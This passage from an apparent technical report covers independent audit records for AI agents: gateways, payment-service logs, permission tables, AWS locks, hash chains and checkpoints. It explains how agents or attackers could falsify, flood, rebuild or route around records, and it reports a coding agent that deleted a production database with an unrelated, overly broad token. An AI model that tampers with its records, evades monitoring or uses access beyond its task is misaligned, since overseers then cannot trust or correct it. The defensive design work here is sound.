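An exit code gives no details of what the program did. It could show that the refund tool finished without an error, but not whether the tool paid 40 dollars or 400. One of the two alterations missed in the 84-run test changed a run's final output, which never went back to the model and so never reached the proxy. For a payment, the operator needs a record from a system that handles the money.

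### The model provider's copy

All these checks assume an honest operator, since whoever owns the ledger's database can rewrite it. The company that hosts the model may hold another copy of the traffic. For the main test, Dai and colleagues retrieved OpenAI's copies of all 708 model calls, and each matched the ledger byte for byte. Comparing the harness's records with either copy gave the same findings. For the two harnesses they added later, OpenAI returned copies of only 192 of 268 calls for one and 234 of 316 for the other, and all of these matched.

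The researchers describe this as a copy that the operator cannot change. It may still be possible to delete it, because OpenAI's *Delete chat completion* documents a command for deleting a stored reply. OpenAI also says that the storage setting always counts as off under its Zero Data Retention option, so there is no stored copy to compare. An operator who wants this evidence has to turn storage on, fetch the copies promptly and make sure that the harness's key cannot delete them.

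The study covered five harnesses, one operator, and fourteen coding tasks of at most seven minutes each, none of which involved moving money. It provides good evidence that an outside ledger can expose a false harness record, but little evidence about how often an operator would catch a payment that bypassed the harness.

### Recording from the operating system

An agent's programs must go through the operating system's kernel to open files, start other programs and connect to the network. *AgentSight* (Zheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) describes a recorder that monitors this activity without changes to the harness. It uses eBPF, a Linux facility for running small programs inside the kernel, to track the agent's processes and any they start, including generated scripts that a harness's log can miss. The recorder slowed Claude Code by an average of 2.9% across three development tasks, from 0.4%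 when compiling code to 4.9% when writing it.

Kernel events show what a program did, but not why. Zheng and colleagues note that an agent writing a data analysis script looks the same at this level as a compromised agent writing malicious code. AgentSight therefore also captures the agent's exchanges with the model and links them to system events by timing, which process started which, and matching names or commands. In one test, a hidden instruction on a web page made an agent send a file of user accounts to an outside server. AgentSight reduced 521 events to 37 and captured the sequence from reading the page to sending the file.

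Such a recorder has to run where the agent can't switch it off. If the refund agent gains administrator rights on its virtual machine, it can disable any recorder inside that machine. A recorder on the host, the physical computer underneath, is harder to reach, but it normally captures only the virtual machine's network traffic and disk writes, not which program caused them. A container shares the host's kernel, so a recorder on the host can follow individual processes inside it. But a container isolates the agent less well, because a flaw in the shared kernel could expose the recorder too.

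Even a recorder outside the agent's virtual machine can capture little about the refund itself. The host can log that the machine contacted the payment service at 14:02, but encryption hides the order number and amount. This kind of record is most useful for commands that run entirely on the agent's machine and for connections the agent has no reason to make. This is how AISI's monitoring caught its agents using Tor.

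### The gateway and the payment service

A refund gateway receives each request before the payment service does. It can log the order, the amount and the agent for every request, including those it refuses, which never reach the payment service. The refund key has to be on the gateway and not on the agent's machine, so that the agent can't send requests directly to the payment service.

A gateway that can both pay and record conflicts with the restriction on the recorder. The operator can reduce the risk by keeping the gateway small, but only a record from another source would reveal a payment that the gateway left out of its own record.

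The payment service is well placed to supply the record. Stripe, a large payment company, creates an entry whenever a customer's program sends it a request. Stripe's *View API request logs* explains how to search these entries by date, by IP address (the network address the request came from) and by the identifier of the object the request created or changed. It also distinguishes requests sent by a program from changes someone made in the Dashboard, Stripe's web interface. Stripe's *List all refunds* documents a command for fetching the refunds themselves.

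This record covers every route to the money, so if the agent finds an old key and bypasses the gateway, the refund still appears at Stripe. Stripe's *Activity logs* covers key management, role changes and settings for moving money, so it could also show when somebody created a new key that allowed the agent to bypass the gateway.

The payment service's record has gaps too. It shows that 400 dollars went back to a customer, but not what the customer wrote or why the agent agreed. It also doesn't include the commands the agent ran on the virtual machine. If all agents reach the payment service through one gateway, the service may record only the gateway's identity, and the operator then needs the gateway's log to tell which agent made the request.

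The entries are also visible only for a limited time. Stripe says its Dashboard shows read-only requests for 31 days and other requests for 15 months. The record of the agent creating a refund would stay visible for 15 months, but a record of it looking up customers' payments would drop out of view after 31 days unless the company had copied it.

*Notarized Agents* (Figuera, 2026) argues that the service receiving an agent's calls should record them when the agent's operator may be dishonest. An operator controls its own proxies and gateways, so their logs cannot protect a customer or a regulator from that operator. In Figuera's protocol, Sello, the receiving service signs a receipt for each call with its own key, encrypts the receipt so that only the agent's owner can read it, and publishes it to a public log designed to reveal later changes. In a test on a laptop, creating a receipt took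 about 0.45 milliseconds of processing.

Figuera reports that no service has adopted Sello, and services have little reason to while nobody requires it. The protocol also produces no receipt when an agent calls no service, which is a serious gap for an agent that works mostly on local files. This matters much less for refunds, because money cannot move without the payment service. Even without signed receipts, an outside auditor can ask to get the records directly from Stripe. If the company exports and forwards them, the auditor is in the position of Daiwa's head office, which received its statements through Iguchi.

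### Recording at the point of signing

An operator can also put the recorder inside the component that proves an agent's identity. *Agent Authenticator* (Ganesan, 2026) proposes a background program that runs with privileges separate from the agent's and keeps its keys in secure hardware. Each key works for one agent at one service. A person signs a mandate that lists which services the agent may use, what it may do there and when the permission expires.

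To issue a refund, the harness would send the request to the authenticator for signing. The authenticator would check the mandate and, for actions that need fresh approval, send a summary to a person's phone. It would then sign or refuse the request and immediately record the agent, mandate, action, target and outcome. Since the payment service would reject unsigned requests, the authenticator could record every call that used its keys without monitoring the operating system.

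The authenticator would sign its entries with an evidence key that is separate from the keys for services. It would also chain the entries together and include the latest fingerprint in each request it signs, which would give the payment service some evidence of the log's state. The authenticator would send a regular signed signal, or heartbeat. An administrator could still stop the authenticator, but the gap in the heartbeats would be detectable.

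Local actions, such as editing a spreadsheet or deleting a file, don't require the authenticator's signature, so they would reach the record only through reports from the harness. Ganesan would include these reports but label them "runtime-reported" to show that they came from the agent's own harness. The authenticator's signature on such an entry would prove that the harness made the report, not that the report was true. Without the label, a reader could easily give a reported file edit the same weight as a refund that the authenticator had signed itself. The models in the Hearsay study made this kind of mistake when they overrated their evidence.

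Ganesan has not built or measured a full version, so the design's reliability is unknown. For the refund company, a signed request shows that the authenticator allowed a refund, but the payment service might then decline it or the connection might fail. The authenticator, like the gateway, can also both act and record. The separate evidence key stops the agent from forging entries, but an attacker who controls the whole authenticator could use both kinds of key. Ganesan's threat model excludes attackers with administrator or kernel privileges on a developer's machine.

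### A combination for the refund agent

| Recorder | What it captures | What it misses | Who could corrupt it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Agent | What the model chooses to report | Whatever the model forgets or hides | The agent, or anyone who can steer it |
| Harness | Messages, reasoning, tool calls and reported results | What scripts do after they start, and sometimes refused calls | The agent, if it can reach the harness or its log; add-ons; the operator |
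| Model-traffic proxy | Requests to the model and its replies | Whether an action happened, and anything that never goes to the model | The harness, by sending false results; whoever runs the proxy or supplies its software |
| Operating system outside the agent's machine | Network traffic and disk writes, plus individual processes if the agent runs in a container | Reasons, and the contents of encrypted requests | The host's administrators, or an agent that breaks out onto the host |
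| Gateway | Refund requests, including refused ones, and which agent made them | Requests by other routes, and local commands | Its administrators, or an attacker who takes it over |
| Payment service | Every refund it pays, by any route | Reasons, local commands, requests that never arrived, and often which agent asked | The payment service, or whoever handles the record on its way to the reader |
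| Signing component | Each call that it signs or refuses, and the authority for it | Local actions, and whether a signed call succeeded | The host's administrators, or an attacker who takes it over |

For refunds, the company should treat the payment service's record as the main one, because it already exists and the payment service is the only recorder in the table that captures every payment, whichever route the agent took. A separate identity that can read refunds but not create them should copy this record regularly to the log store. A company that can maintain only one independent record should start with this one.

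The company should then add a gateway that holds the refund key and logs every request, including those it refuses. The log records which agent made each request, and comparing it with the payment service's record reveals any payments missing from the log. If an attacker takes over the gateway and pays out 400 dollars without logging it, the payment service's record will show a payment with no matching request in the gateway's log. The same mismatch appears if the agent obtains a key and bypasses the gateway. An attacker who takes over the copying identity could falsify the company's copy, but could not pay anyone or change the original.

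Commands on the virtual machine need their own recorder because neither the gateway nor the payment service records them. The agent here uses commands for jobs such as searching a spreadsheet, so running them in a container and recording processes from the host would give the most useful detail. If the company keeps the full virtual machine, it can record network traffic from outside, but it will know less about what happened inside. It should then treat the harness's account of local commands as runtime-reported.

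The harness log should stay, since it is the easiest place to find out why the agent approved a refund. A model-traffic proxy is worth adding if the company expects disputes about those reasons, for example over whether the model received a customer's message. The proxy is less urgent than the gateway, because a false explanation for a refund is less harmful than a refund with no record. The signing component could take over the gateway's job of authorising calls once someone has built it and payment services accept its signatures. The company would still need the payment service's record to check the signing component.

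## Dividing the permissions

A recorder outside the agent's machine protects the record only if the agent has no way to change what the recorder writes or where the entries go. The refund company therefore has to decide what each identity involved in a refund may do. There are six:

- The agent requests refunds and runs commands on its own virtual machine.
- The gateway recorder receives each request, writes an entry for it and passes it on.
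- The key holder has the payment service's secret key and issues the refund.
- The log store keeps the entries.
- The log reader looks up entries for investigators and auditors.
- The administrator sets up the other five.

The gateway recorder and the key holder should be separate programs, because a single program doing both jobs could pay out money and leave out the entry. Separating them solves this problem as long as the recorder can't invent refunds. The key holder should therefore accept a request only if it carries the agent's digital signature over the order number and amount and doesn't repeat an earlier request. The request must also come from the recorder, so that the agent can't go around it.

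### The permission table

In this table, "act" means issuing a refund, and the other columns refer to the independent record of the refund. The agent's commands on its virtual machine need a similar table, with a recorder on the host replacing the gateway recorder.

| Identity | Act | Append | Read | Alter | Delete | Configure or stop recording | Grant permissions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
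| Agent | Request only | No | No | No | No | No | No |
| Gateway recorder | No | Yes | No | No | No | No | No |
| Key holder | Yes, on a signed request | No | No | No | No | No | No |
| Log store | No | Only what the recorder sends | Only to serve the reader | No | Only after the retention period | No | No |
| Log reader | No | No | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| Administrator | No | No | No | No | No | Yes, with an alert | Yes, with an alert and a second person's approval |

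The agent must be able to request refunds, but it never holds the key that moves the money. It has no legitimate reason to alter or delete an entry in the record, because the right way to correct a mistaken refund is to add a second entry, as bookkeepers do. It also doesn't need to configure or stop recording.

Read access to the record is easier to justify, but the agent can use the order system instead to check whether an order already has a refund. Reading the record would also show the agent which of its actions leave entries, and the ExploitGym agents planned their tampering around what they thought a reader would check. *L3M* (Eisenach, George and colleagues, 2026) describes a harness that lets agents read their own log through tools, because the log is also their memory. Only the harness writes that log, which makes it an agent log in this report's terms. The refund company could let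 the agent read the harness log in the same way and keep the independent record closed to it.

The last cell in the agent's row matters most, because an agent that could grant permissions could turn every other "No" into a "Yes". In L3M, an agent can give permissions to agents it creates, but never to itself and never more than it has. Eisenach and colleagues proved both rules in Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check. The proofs cover only the ledgers that agents can write, so a person could still later grant an agent too many permissions.

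### Why the agent gets no append-only access

Append-only access lets an identity add entries without changing or removing old ones. An agent with this access could still add a false entry, such as one stating that a manager approved the 400 dollars on order 5512 or that the customer returned the money. The genuine entry would remain next to the false one, and a reader would have to work out which to believe.

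An agent with append-only access can also flood the log. Suppose an agent that normally issues 200 refunds a day writes 200,000 invented entries overnight. Anyone investigating a real refund has to find it among the fakes. If the log has a size limit and discards its oldest entries when full, the flood also destroys old records, even though the agent has no permission to delete anything.

The gateway prevents invented refunds because it records only requests it receives, but the agent can still flood the log by sending thousands of them. The recorder should cap the number it accepts per minute and write a single entry stating how many it rejected. It should take the agent's name from the signature, not from the text of the request. It should also label the agent's stated reason as the agent's own words and strip line breaks that could make part of that reason look like a separate entry.

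### The other rows

The gateway recorder can only append entries. It doesn't need to read old ones, and if it could, an attacker who took it over would also get the customers' details. It shouldn't be able to change its own settings either, because an attacker could then quietly narrow what it records.

The gateway recorder should write one entry before passing a request on and another when the outcome comes back. L3M also stores the record of an action before starting it, though Eisenach and colleagues note that a crash can still leave an action without a record of its result. A first entry without a second therefore marks a refund to check with the payment service. If the store doesn't accept the first entry, the recorder should hold the refund back. Otherwise an agent could flood the store until it stopped working and then issue refunds without a record. This rule makes customers wait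 for their money whenever the store is down.

The key holder can issue refunds, so an attacker who takes it over can pay someone without leaving an entry in the gateway's log. The key holder must therefore have no control over the company's copy of the payment service's record. The separate identity that makes this copy needs only append permission in the store.

The log store accepts entries, serves them to the reader and deletes them when the retention period ends. Its "No" under "alter" means that its software does not permit changes to entries. Whoever runs the underlying disks could still change an entry, and only a fingerprint held by another party would reveal the change.

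The log reader should fetch entries directly from the store. If the administrator or the agent forwards them, the reader depends on that identity, as Daiwa's branch depended on Iguchi. Investigators who want to annotate entries can keep their notes in a separate file, so they don't need write access to the log.

Someone has to turn on recording and grant permissions, so the administrator can't have "No" in every column. But an identity that can grant permissions can normally grant itself the rest. The five "No" cells in the administrator's row are therefore reliable only if other controls enforce them: a second person who must approve changes, an alert the administrator can't silence, and a lock the administrator can't remove.

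### The same table in AWS

Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, has controls for most of these cells. An AWS account is a container for machines, storage and identities. A company can group its accounts into an organisation, with a management account at the top.

AWS's *Security OU* describes a Log Archive account that only collects and keeps logs. A different account, Security Tooling, manages CloudTrail, the service that records operations on a company's AWS systems. According to AWS, this separates managing the trail from using the logs. Other accounts in the organisation can view the trail but not change it. An operator can also set the storage bucket to accept only data from that trail, which keeps other identities from adding false files.

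CloudTrail does not record refunds, because those happen at the payment service. The gateway recorder would send its entries to its own bucket in the Log Archive account, and CloudTrail would record changes to the permissions that control access to that bucket. By default, CloudTrail leaves out data events, which include operations on individual stored files. An attempt to delete the entry for order 5512 would therefore not appear in CloudTrail unless the company had already turned on data events for the bucket.

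The company can use service control policies to enforce the "No" cells under "configure or stop recording". AWS's *Service control policy examples* calls these policies coarse-grained guardrails, which limit what identities in an account can do but grant no permissions. A sample policy from AWS blocks deleting, stopping or updating a chosen trail, as well as changing which events it selects. AWS suggests testing the policy by logging in under a role that has CloudTrail access, trying to stop the trail and checking that AWS refuses.

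An explicit denial is useful because companies often grant permissions in large bundles. AWS warns that anyone with its ready-made full-access policy for CloudTrail can disable the most important auditing functions in the account. According to Towards the Cloud, a denial at any level of the organisation overrides permissions below it, but service control policies don't apply to the management account. The company should therefore never run the agent or its gateway there.

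The retention lock is the control that applies even to the administrator. AWS's *Locking objects with Object Lock* describes the two modes available in S3, the AWS storage service. In governance mode, users with a special permission can still delete a locked file. AWS's web console adds the necessary override to their requests by default, so they could delete an entry without meaning to bypass the lock. In compliance mode, nobody can delete the file or shorten its retention period, including the root user, who otherwise has full control of the account. The only way to remove the file early is to delete the whole AWS account. Compliance mode is the better choice for the refund record, but the company should first test its retention period in governance mode because it can't shorten the period once compliance mode is on.

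Even in compliance mode, permission to write allows more than appending. When someone writes to an existing file name, S3 keeps the locked version and adds a newer one. An attacker in control of the gateway recorder could store a second version of the entry for order 5512, listing 40 dollars instead of 400. Both would survive, but a reader who asked for the file by name would get the newer one. An ordinary delete request also succeeds, adding a marker that makes the file look deleted. The log reader therefore has to list every version and treat a second version or a delete marker as a warning.

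A retention period set on a single file overrides the bucket's default, so a recorder with permission to set retention could write an entry whose protection expires the next day. The company should withhold that permission from the recorder and set a minimum period in the bucket's policy.

Reading the record can require two permissions, one for the file and one for the key that decrypts it. This helps keep curious employees out, but anyone who can disable the key can make the whole record unreadable, so the key should have the same protection as the bucket.

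The company can use alerts to detect changes that it can't forbid. AWS recommends AWS Config and IAM Access Analyzer to watch for unexpected changes to permissions. GuardDuty looks for signs of attack in its own copy of the CloudTrail stream, so changing the bucket's permissions doesn't affect it, but somebody can still disable GuardDuty itself. Any alert should go to someone other than the administrator, who may be the person making the change. *AWS Research Cloud Security*, from the US standards agency NIST, includes a ready-made rule that the company can use to forbid changes to the log archive's permissions.

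### Indirect overlap

A company could set all of this up correctly and still leave the agent a way in. An overlap is any chain of grants, role changes, shared machines, recovery accounts or deployment pipelines that leads from the actor to the record. Each of these could happen at the refund company:

- The agent can edit the file that lists who may write to the log store.
- The agent's role can switch to a maintenance role, which can switch to the recorder's role.
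- The recorder runs on the agent's virtual machine, where an agent with administrator rights can read the recorder's key.
- Password resets for the log store go to the customer support inbox, which the agent reads all day.
- The agent can change code that a pipeline later installs on the recorder's machine.

The permission table shows P, the permissions that each identity holds directly. P\* also includes the permissions it can reach through other identities. To find the agent's P\*, a reviewer lists what the agent can write, which secrets it can read and which roles it can take on. The reviewer then finds every identity that runs what the agent writes, uses one of those secrets or has one of those roles, and adds its permissions to the agent's. The reviewer repeats this for each identity added until there are no more to add. The principle holds if the agent's final permissions include no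 way to write, change, delete, redirect or switch off the record.

AWS's *AGENTSEC03-BP02 Separate agent and human user permission* recommends an organisation-wide rule that stops any identity tagged as an agent from taking on a role meant for people. The company could use a similar rule to keep the agent out of the recorder's role. The rule relies on the tag, so the agent must not be able to change its own tags.

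Recovery powers are easy to miss because they are rarely used. From the Security Tooling account, someone with the right permission can act as the root user of another account in the organisation, to delete a faulty bucket policy or restore root credentials that the company had removed. These powers therefore give someone in the account that manages logging a way into the account that stores the logs. A compliance lock would still protect existing entries from them, but not entries that have yet to arrive.

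### A clean table and a two-step chain

Suppose the agent maintains a few scripts for searching orders and commits its changes to the company's code repository. A deployment pipeline, software that installs code from a repository, then puts the scripts on the agent's machine. The same pipeline installs the gateway recorder's program and changes recording settings.

This is a fairly ordinary arrangement. AWS recommends changing the configuration of Security Lake, its log collection service, through a pipeline and blocking manual changes. Its sample deny policy for CloudTrail exempts an infrastructure automation role, the kind such a pipeline uses.

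The agent's row in the permission table looks clean, with "No" in every column about the record. But the agent can commit a new version of the recorder's program that skips refunds above 300 dollars. The pipeline then installs it. In the notation used earlier,

P(agent) ∩ L = ∅, but P\*(agent) ∩ L = {replace the recorder's program, change recording settings}.

The explicit denial doesn't help, because the pipeline has the exempt role. CloudTrail would record any change to the trail under the pipeline's name rather than the agent's.

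One change repairs this. The company moves the agent's scripts to a repository of their own, with a pipeline that can install programs only on the agent's machine:

| Identity | Before | After |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Agent | Requests refunds; commits to the company's repository | Requests refunds; commits to its own repository |
| Company pipeline | Installs programs on any machine; changes recording settings | The same |
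| Agent's pipeline | Does not exist | Installs scripts on the agent's machine |

The agent can still influence a pipeline, but that chain now ends at the agent's own machine, which the agent already controlled. So P\*(agent) ∩ L = ∅, as long as the new pipeline's role can't create or edit other roles.

The company could instead require a person to approve each of the agent's commits. This would be cheaper, but it would leave the chain in place and rely on a tired reviewer to notice one bad line among many harmless ones.

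After the repair, the company pipeline can also still replace both the key holder's program and the recorder's. Whoever controls that pipeline could pay out money without recording the payment, even though the permission table lists the key holder and recorder as separate identities.

### Counting domains instead of components

Wu, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Who Can Make the Action Happen?*, offer a way to analyse this problem by grouping components into trust domains, each containing one or more programs. Components belong to the same domain if they share administration, updates, keys or organisational control, or if one attack would compromise them together.

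The analyst then lists every way that an action could come about, including through updates, recovery and emergency overrides. For each way w, let Req(w) be the set of domains that have to take part. A group of domains X can cause the action if it contains all the domains needed for at least one of them:

Req(w) ⊆ X for some feasible w.

The smallest groups that satisfy this condition show how many independent parties an attacker must control. Adding another component to an existing domain never makes such a group larger.

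Wu and colleagues apply this to an AI agent that transfers money through four components. If party A administers and can update all four, Req(w) = {A}, and A can make the transfer alone. If party B controls the final checkpoint, including its updates and recovery, Req(w) = {A, B}, although the number of components is still four. In another example, a payment needs approval from two of three approvers, but all three recover their accounts through one identity service, so whoever controls that service can supply both approvals.

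Recovery can also weaken a system that does have several independent domains. Wu and colleagues, who work for the security company Havenlon, analysed one of its protocols, in which an action normally needs five domains. Replacing a certificate opened a route that needs only three.

For the refund company, the action to consider is a hidden refund, one that appears in neither the gateway's log nor the company's copy of the payment service's record. The key holder can pay without going through the gateway, and the identity that copies the payment service's record can leave the payment out. If the same administrator can update both, the smallest group that can hide a refund is {administrator}, and a third logging program under that administrator would not change this. If the finance department runs the copying under its own account, with its own updates and recovery, the smallest group becomes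 {administrator, finance}. But if both accounts belong to one AWS organisation, whoever controls its management account may be able to reach both, and the smallest group would again be a single domain.

The framework separates control over evidence from control over the action. It divides control over evidence into five powers: producing an account of what happened, attesting to it, preserving it, suppressing it and deciding which account is official. Wu and colleagues illustrate this with a software deployment system in which one domain can always deploy by itself. In one version, outside domains preserve contrary accounts and decide which account is official. In the other, the deploying domain controls preservation, suppression and the choice of official account. Permission to deploy is the same in both versions, so an operator can't learn who controls the record by studying who can act.

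They call the second version evidence-control collapse. It requires a group that can act, can suppress every contrary account and can choose the official one without anyone else's agreement. A harness that writes its own log doesn't meet that definition, so the definition is consistent with keeping the harness log alongside an independent record. But it is too lenient as a test of safety. On a strict reading, Daiwa would have passed because Bankers Trust preserved a true ledger that Iguchi couldn't suppress, yet his losses stayed hidden.

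All of the framework's examples are models rather than measurements of working systems. Its answers also depend on the list of routes the analyst supplies, which will omit a credential that can delete the logs if nobody knows it can.

### PocketOS and where copies are kept

In April 2026, PocketOS, which makes software for car rental firms, lost its production database because of an overlooked credential of this kind. According to ITPro's *Nine seconds was all it took for an AI agent to wipe*, the company's founder, Jer Crane, was using the coding agent Cursor with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 for a routine task in a test environment. The agent ran into a credential that didn't match and decided to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, PocketOS's cloud provider. It guessed that the deletion would affect only the test environment, but the volume held the live data.

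The agent had found the access token it needed in a file unrelated to its task. Financial Express's *'AI Agent just destroyed our production data and confessed in writing'* reported that Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains. He didn't know that it also worked for every other operation at Railway, including deleting volumes. A permission table based on what each token was for would have shown this one as harmless, able only to add and remove domains.

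Railway employee Mahmoud Abdelwahab largely agreed about the token. In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, he wrote that it covered everything in the customer's account. Railway offered narrower tokens, he wrote, but its process for creating tokens didn't make the right choice obvious. Customers had 48 hours to undo a deletion made in the web dashboard, but the programming interface that the agent used deleted the volume immediately. Railway has since added the same delay to that interface.

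Accounts of the backups differ. Crane wrote that the single request had deleted them along with the database, because Railway kept them on the same volume. Abdelwahab wrote that the deletion had made them look unavailable in the dashboard. Railway also keeps disaster backups at another site, even if the customer hasn't set up backups. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Crane wrote that Railway still couldn't tell him whether it could recover the data from its own infrastructure. Railway later recovered the data, though Abdelwahab did not specify from which copy.

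PocketOS lost business data rather than an audit log, and nothing suggests that the agent meant to hide what it had done. But the token would have been just as dangerous to a log, since it could remove PocketOS's access to both its database and the backups. The disaster backups were safer because Railway held them at another site, under its own control.

In *What are best practices for backing up the production data?*, a customer posting as document8n asked Railway's forum how to prepare for such an incident. A reply on Railway's behalf recommended an off-site copy. It said that a storage bucket in the same project is convenient but isn't a real backup if something takes down the whole project. The reply also mentioned work to separate backups from volumes. As of December 2026, Railway's *Backups* still warned that wiping a volume deletes all its backups.

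The refund company should therefore check whether any single credential can delete both the log and its copy. A second bucket in the same AWS account protects against a damaged file, but not against someone who can delete the account. The copy should be in an account with a different administrator and recovery address, preferably with another provider. The identity that makes the copy should be able to read the log and append to the copy, but not delete from either.

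## Protecting the stored record

So far the refund company has protected its log store with permissions, which someone with enough authority could change. Other protections act on the entries themselves. Some stop people from deleting entries, and others let a later reader detect changes. The right choice depends on whether the company is guarding against the agent, an intruder who has broken into the recorder, the administrator of the store or its own management.

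### Append-only files and write-once storage

The simplest protection is an append-only file. On Linux, an administrator can set a flag that lets programs add lines to the end of a file but not overwrite, shorten or delete it. The `sed` command that removed order 5512 would fail on such a file, and an agent confined to an ordinary account could not clear the flag. But anyone with administrator rights can clear it, edit the file and set it again, so an outside auditor can't treat the flag as proof that the record is unaltered.

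The compliance lock in Amazon's S3 storage takes this power away from the administrator too. Microsoft's and Google's clouds offer similar locks. *NovaFabric* (Seyedkazemi Ardebili, 2026) describes an experimental system that seals the record of each agent run and can store it under any of the three locks.

Of the protections covered here, only write-once storage prevents deletion. *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines*, by Schneier and Kelsey, points out that cryptography can reveal that entries are missing but can't stop anyone from deleting them. To prevent deletion, it recommends physical media such as write-once disks or paper printouts. A cloud lock protects the record from everyone except the provider, which controls the lock's software.

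### Hash chains

A hash function H turns data of any length into a short fingerprint of fixed length, often 32 bytes. Changing one character of the data gives a completely different fingerprint, and nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs with the same one. In a hash chain, each fingerprint also covers the one before it. dos Santos (2026), in *From Capability to Assurance in Autonomous Penetration-Testing Harnesses*, gives the formula for the i-th record, r_i, as

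h_i = H(r_i ‖ h_{i−1}),

where ‖ joins two pieces of data and h_0 is the fingerprint of a fixed starting value.

Suppose an intruder changes the refund on order 5512 from 400 dollars to 40. A reader who recomputes that entry's fingerprint will get a value that doesn't match the stored one. If the intruder replaces the stored fingerprint as well, the next entry fails the check, because its fingerprint depended on the old value. Removing an entry or swapping two entries breaks the chain in the same way.

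But the formula contains no secret. Someone who controls the whole chain can change an entry and then recompute every later fingerprint, which takes a laptop seconds even for a million entries. Here is a short chain before and after such a rebuild, with invented four-character fingerprints:

| Entry | Original fingerprint | Fingerprint after the rebuild |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Order 5511, 25 dollars | a41c | a41c |
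| Order 5512, 400 dollars, changed to 40 | 7f02 | c93e |
| Order 5513, 60 dollars | 18bd | 5e70 |
| Order 5514, 15 dollars | e6a9 | 0b4d |

Every link in the rebuilt chain is valid, so a reader who has only the log cannot tell that it was rebuilt. A chain alone therefore protects against someone who can edit only part of the log, but not against the administrator of the store.

Software can easily have the chain but no defence against a rebuild. NeuroSploit, the hacking agent that dos Santos built and studied, passed its tests for detecting altered, removed and reordered records. But the tested version had no outside copy of its fingerprints, so a full rebuild would have gone unnoticed.

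### Keys that the recorder destroys

One way to prevent a rebuild is to make each link depend on a key that no longer exists. Schneier and Kelsey (1999), in *Secure Audit Logs to Support Computer Forensics*, designed such a log for a machine that an attacker might later capture. The machine begins with a secret key, A_0, and gives a copy to a trusted verifier. For entry j, it computes the chain's fingerprint, Y_j, and then a tag:

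Z_j = MAC(A_j, Y_j).

A message authentication code (MAC) is a fingerprint that only someone with the key can compute. The machine then derives the next key, A_{j+1} = H(A_j), and overwrites A_j. Because H is one-way, nobody can compute A_j from A_{j+1}.

Suppose an attacker takes over the recorder just after entry 500. The attacker finds A_501 and can write any entry from 501 onwards. But to change entry 400 undetected, the attacker would need A_400, which the recorder has already destroyed. The verifier can still derive A_400 from A_0 and will find that the changed entry has the wrong tag.

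The attacker could instead delete the last hundred entries and leave a shorter log in which every tag is valid. Schneier and Kelsey guard against this by ending each finished log with a closing entry, which the attacker cannot forge at an earlier position. But while the log is open, the verifier may not know how many entries to expect. *Rethinking Tamper-Evident Logging* (Zhao, Shoaib et al., 2025) describes this weakness in KennyLoggings, an earlier system that stored its tags unencrypted, so an attacker could delete recent entries and present an old tag as the current one. The paper's own system, Nitro, encrypts the tags it stores.

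Evolving keys protect earlier entries from a later intruder, but not from an operator who meant to cheat from the beginning, because that operator could keep a copy of A_0. The verifier's copy can also be used to forge entries, so the refund company should give it to someone who can't write to the log store. A later variant by Jason Holt replaces the shared secret with digital signatures, which a verifier can check without being able to forge. *Interesting bit of a quote* (Travis H., 2006) reproduces a message in which Kelsey mentions this variant and adds that all such logs work only if the entries are true when the machine writes them. Seyedkazemi Ardebili likewise warns that whoever holds NovaFabric's signing key can sign a false record that no later check will detect.

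### Checkpoints held by another party

The other way to expose a rebuild is to give the chain's latest fingerprint to somebody else. Suppose the company's outside auditor received e6a9, the last fingerprint in the table, before the rebuild. The altered log now ends in 0b4d, and the administrator has no practical way to find false entries that produce e6a9. The auditor keeps only 32 bytes per checkpoint and doesn't need to see customer data until there is a dispute.

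Checkpoints guard against tampering by the company's own management only if their holder is independent of it. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) notes that an append-only log within the operator's trust domain may reveal tampering but still requires people to trust the operator. A finance department that holds the checkpoints can expose a dishonest log administrator, but this gives a customer little assurance if the company itself wants to hide a refund from a court. The log store should also send checkpoints directly to their holder, for the same reason that the log reader fetches entries directly.

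A dishonest operator could also keep two logs and show one to the auditor and the other to a customer's lawyer. Each log would match the checkpoints its reader had received, but the readers could expose the deception by comparing their checkpoints. In NovaFabric's design, several independent witnesses sign every checkpoint, so a reader can reject any that lacks their signatures.

A match shows only that nobody has changed the entries since the checkpoint. The entries may already have been false when they arrived, as aider's falsified records were.

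### Tree-structured logs

Checking one old entry against a checkpoint is slow with a chain, because the auditor has to recompute every later link. A tree makes the check much shorter. As transparency.dev's *Verifiable data structures* explains, the log store fingerprints each entry, then fingerprints each pair of fingerprints, and repeats this until only one remains. That last fingerprint serves as the checkpoint.

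In a log of four entries, suppose the company wants to prove that entry 3 is present. It sends the auditor entry 3, the fingerprint of entry 4 and the joint fingerprint of entries 1 and 2. The auditor combines these and compares the result with the top fingerprint. This proof needs two fingerprints, and each doubling of the log adds one more. A log of 1,048,576 entries has 2^20 of them, so the proof needs 20 fingerprints:

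20 × 32 bytes = 640 bytes.

With a chain, the proof for an entry halfway through would need a fingerprint for each of the 524,288 later entries, or almost 17 megabytes. In *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, Crosby and Wallach (2009) reported that their prototype's proof for a log of 80 million events took 3 kilobytes, compared with 800 megabytes for a classic hash chain.

Their main contribution was a second kind of proof, which shows that a newer checkpoint's log still contains everything in an older one. The log store sends just enough fingerprints for the auditor to rebuild both checkpoints from the same tree. Without this proof, an auditor who receives a new checkpoint every ten minutes can't tell whether the checkpoints describe the same history.

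Crosby and Wallach stress that somebody has to ask for these proofs, because a tree reveals nothing if nobody examines the log. In their model, the log's operator is completely untrusted, at least one auditor is honest, and some auditor examines every checkpoint.

A chain is enough for the refund log, which would take almost 14 years to reach a million entries at 200 refunds a day. A log of commands is a better candidate for a tree, because an agent that runs 30 commands a minute around the clock would produce a million entries in less than 25 days. A single processor core should be able to keep up with that rate, since Crosby and Wallach's prototype handled 1,750 events a second on one core.

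### The delay before an entry is safe

Checkpoints leave the newest entries uncovered. If an agent takes 30 actions a minute and the log store sends a checkpoint every 10 minutes, then just before the next checkpoint there can be

30 × 10 = 300

entries that no outside party can vouch for. Someone who controls the store could rewrite any of them without contradicting a checkpoint. A checkpoint every minute would reduce the number to 30.

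Whoever controls the store could alter or delete these 300 entries, but the agent may not be able to. The risk from the agent depends on how long it can still reach an entry after the action. For refunds, that time should be zero, because the gateway holds each request until the log store has accepted the entry. Checkpoints can then be less frequent without giving the agent a chance to tamper with the record.

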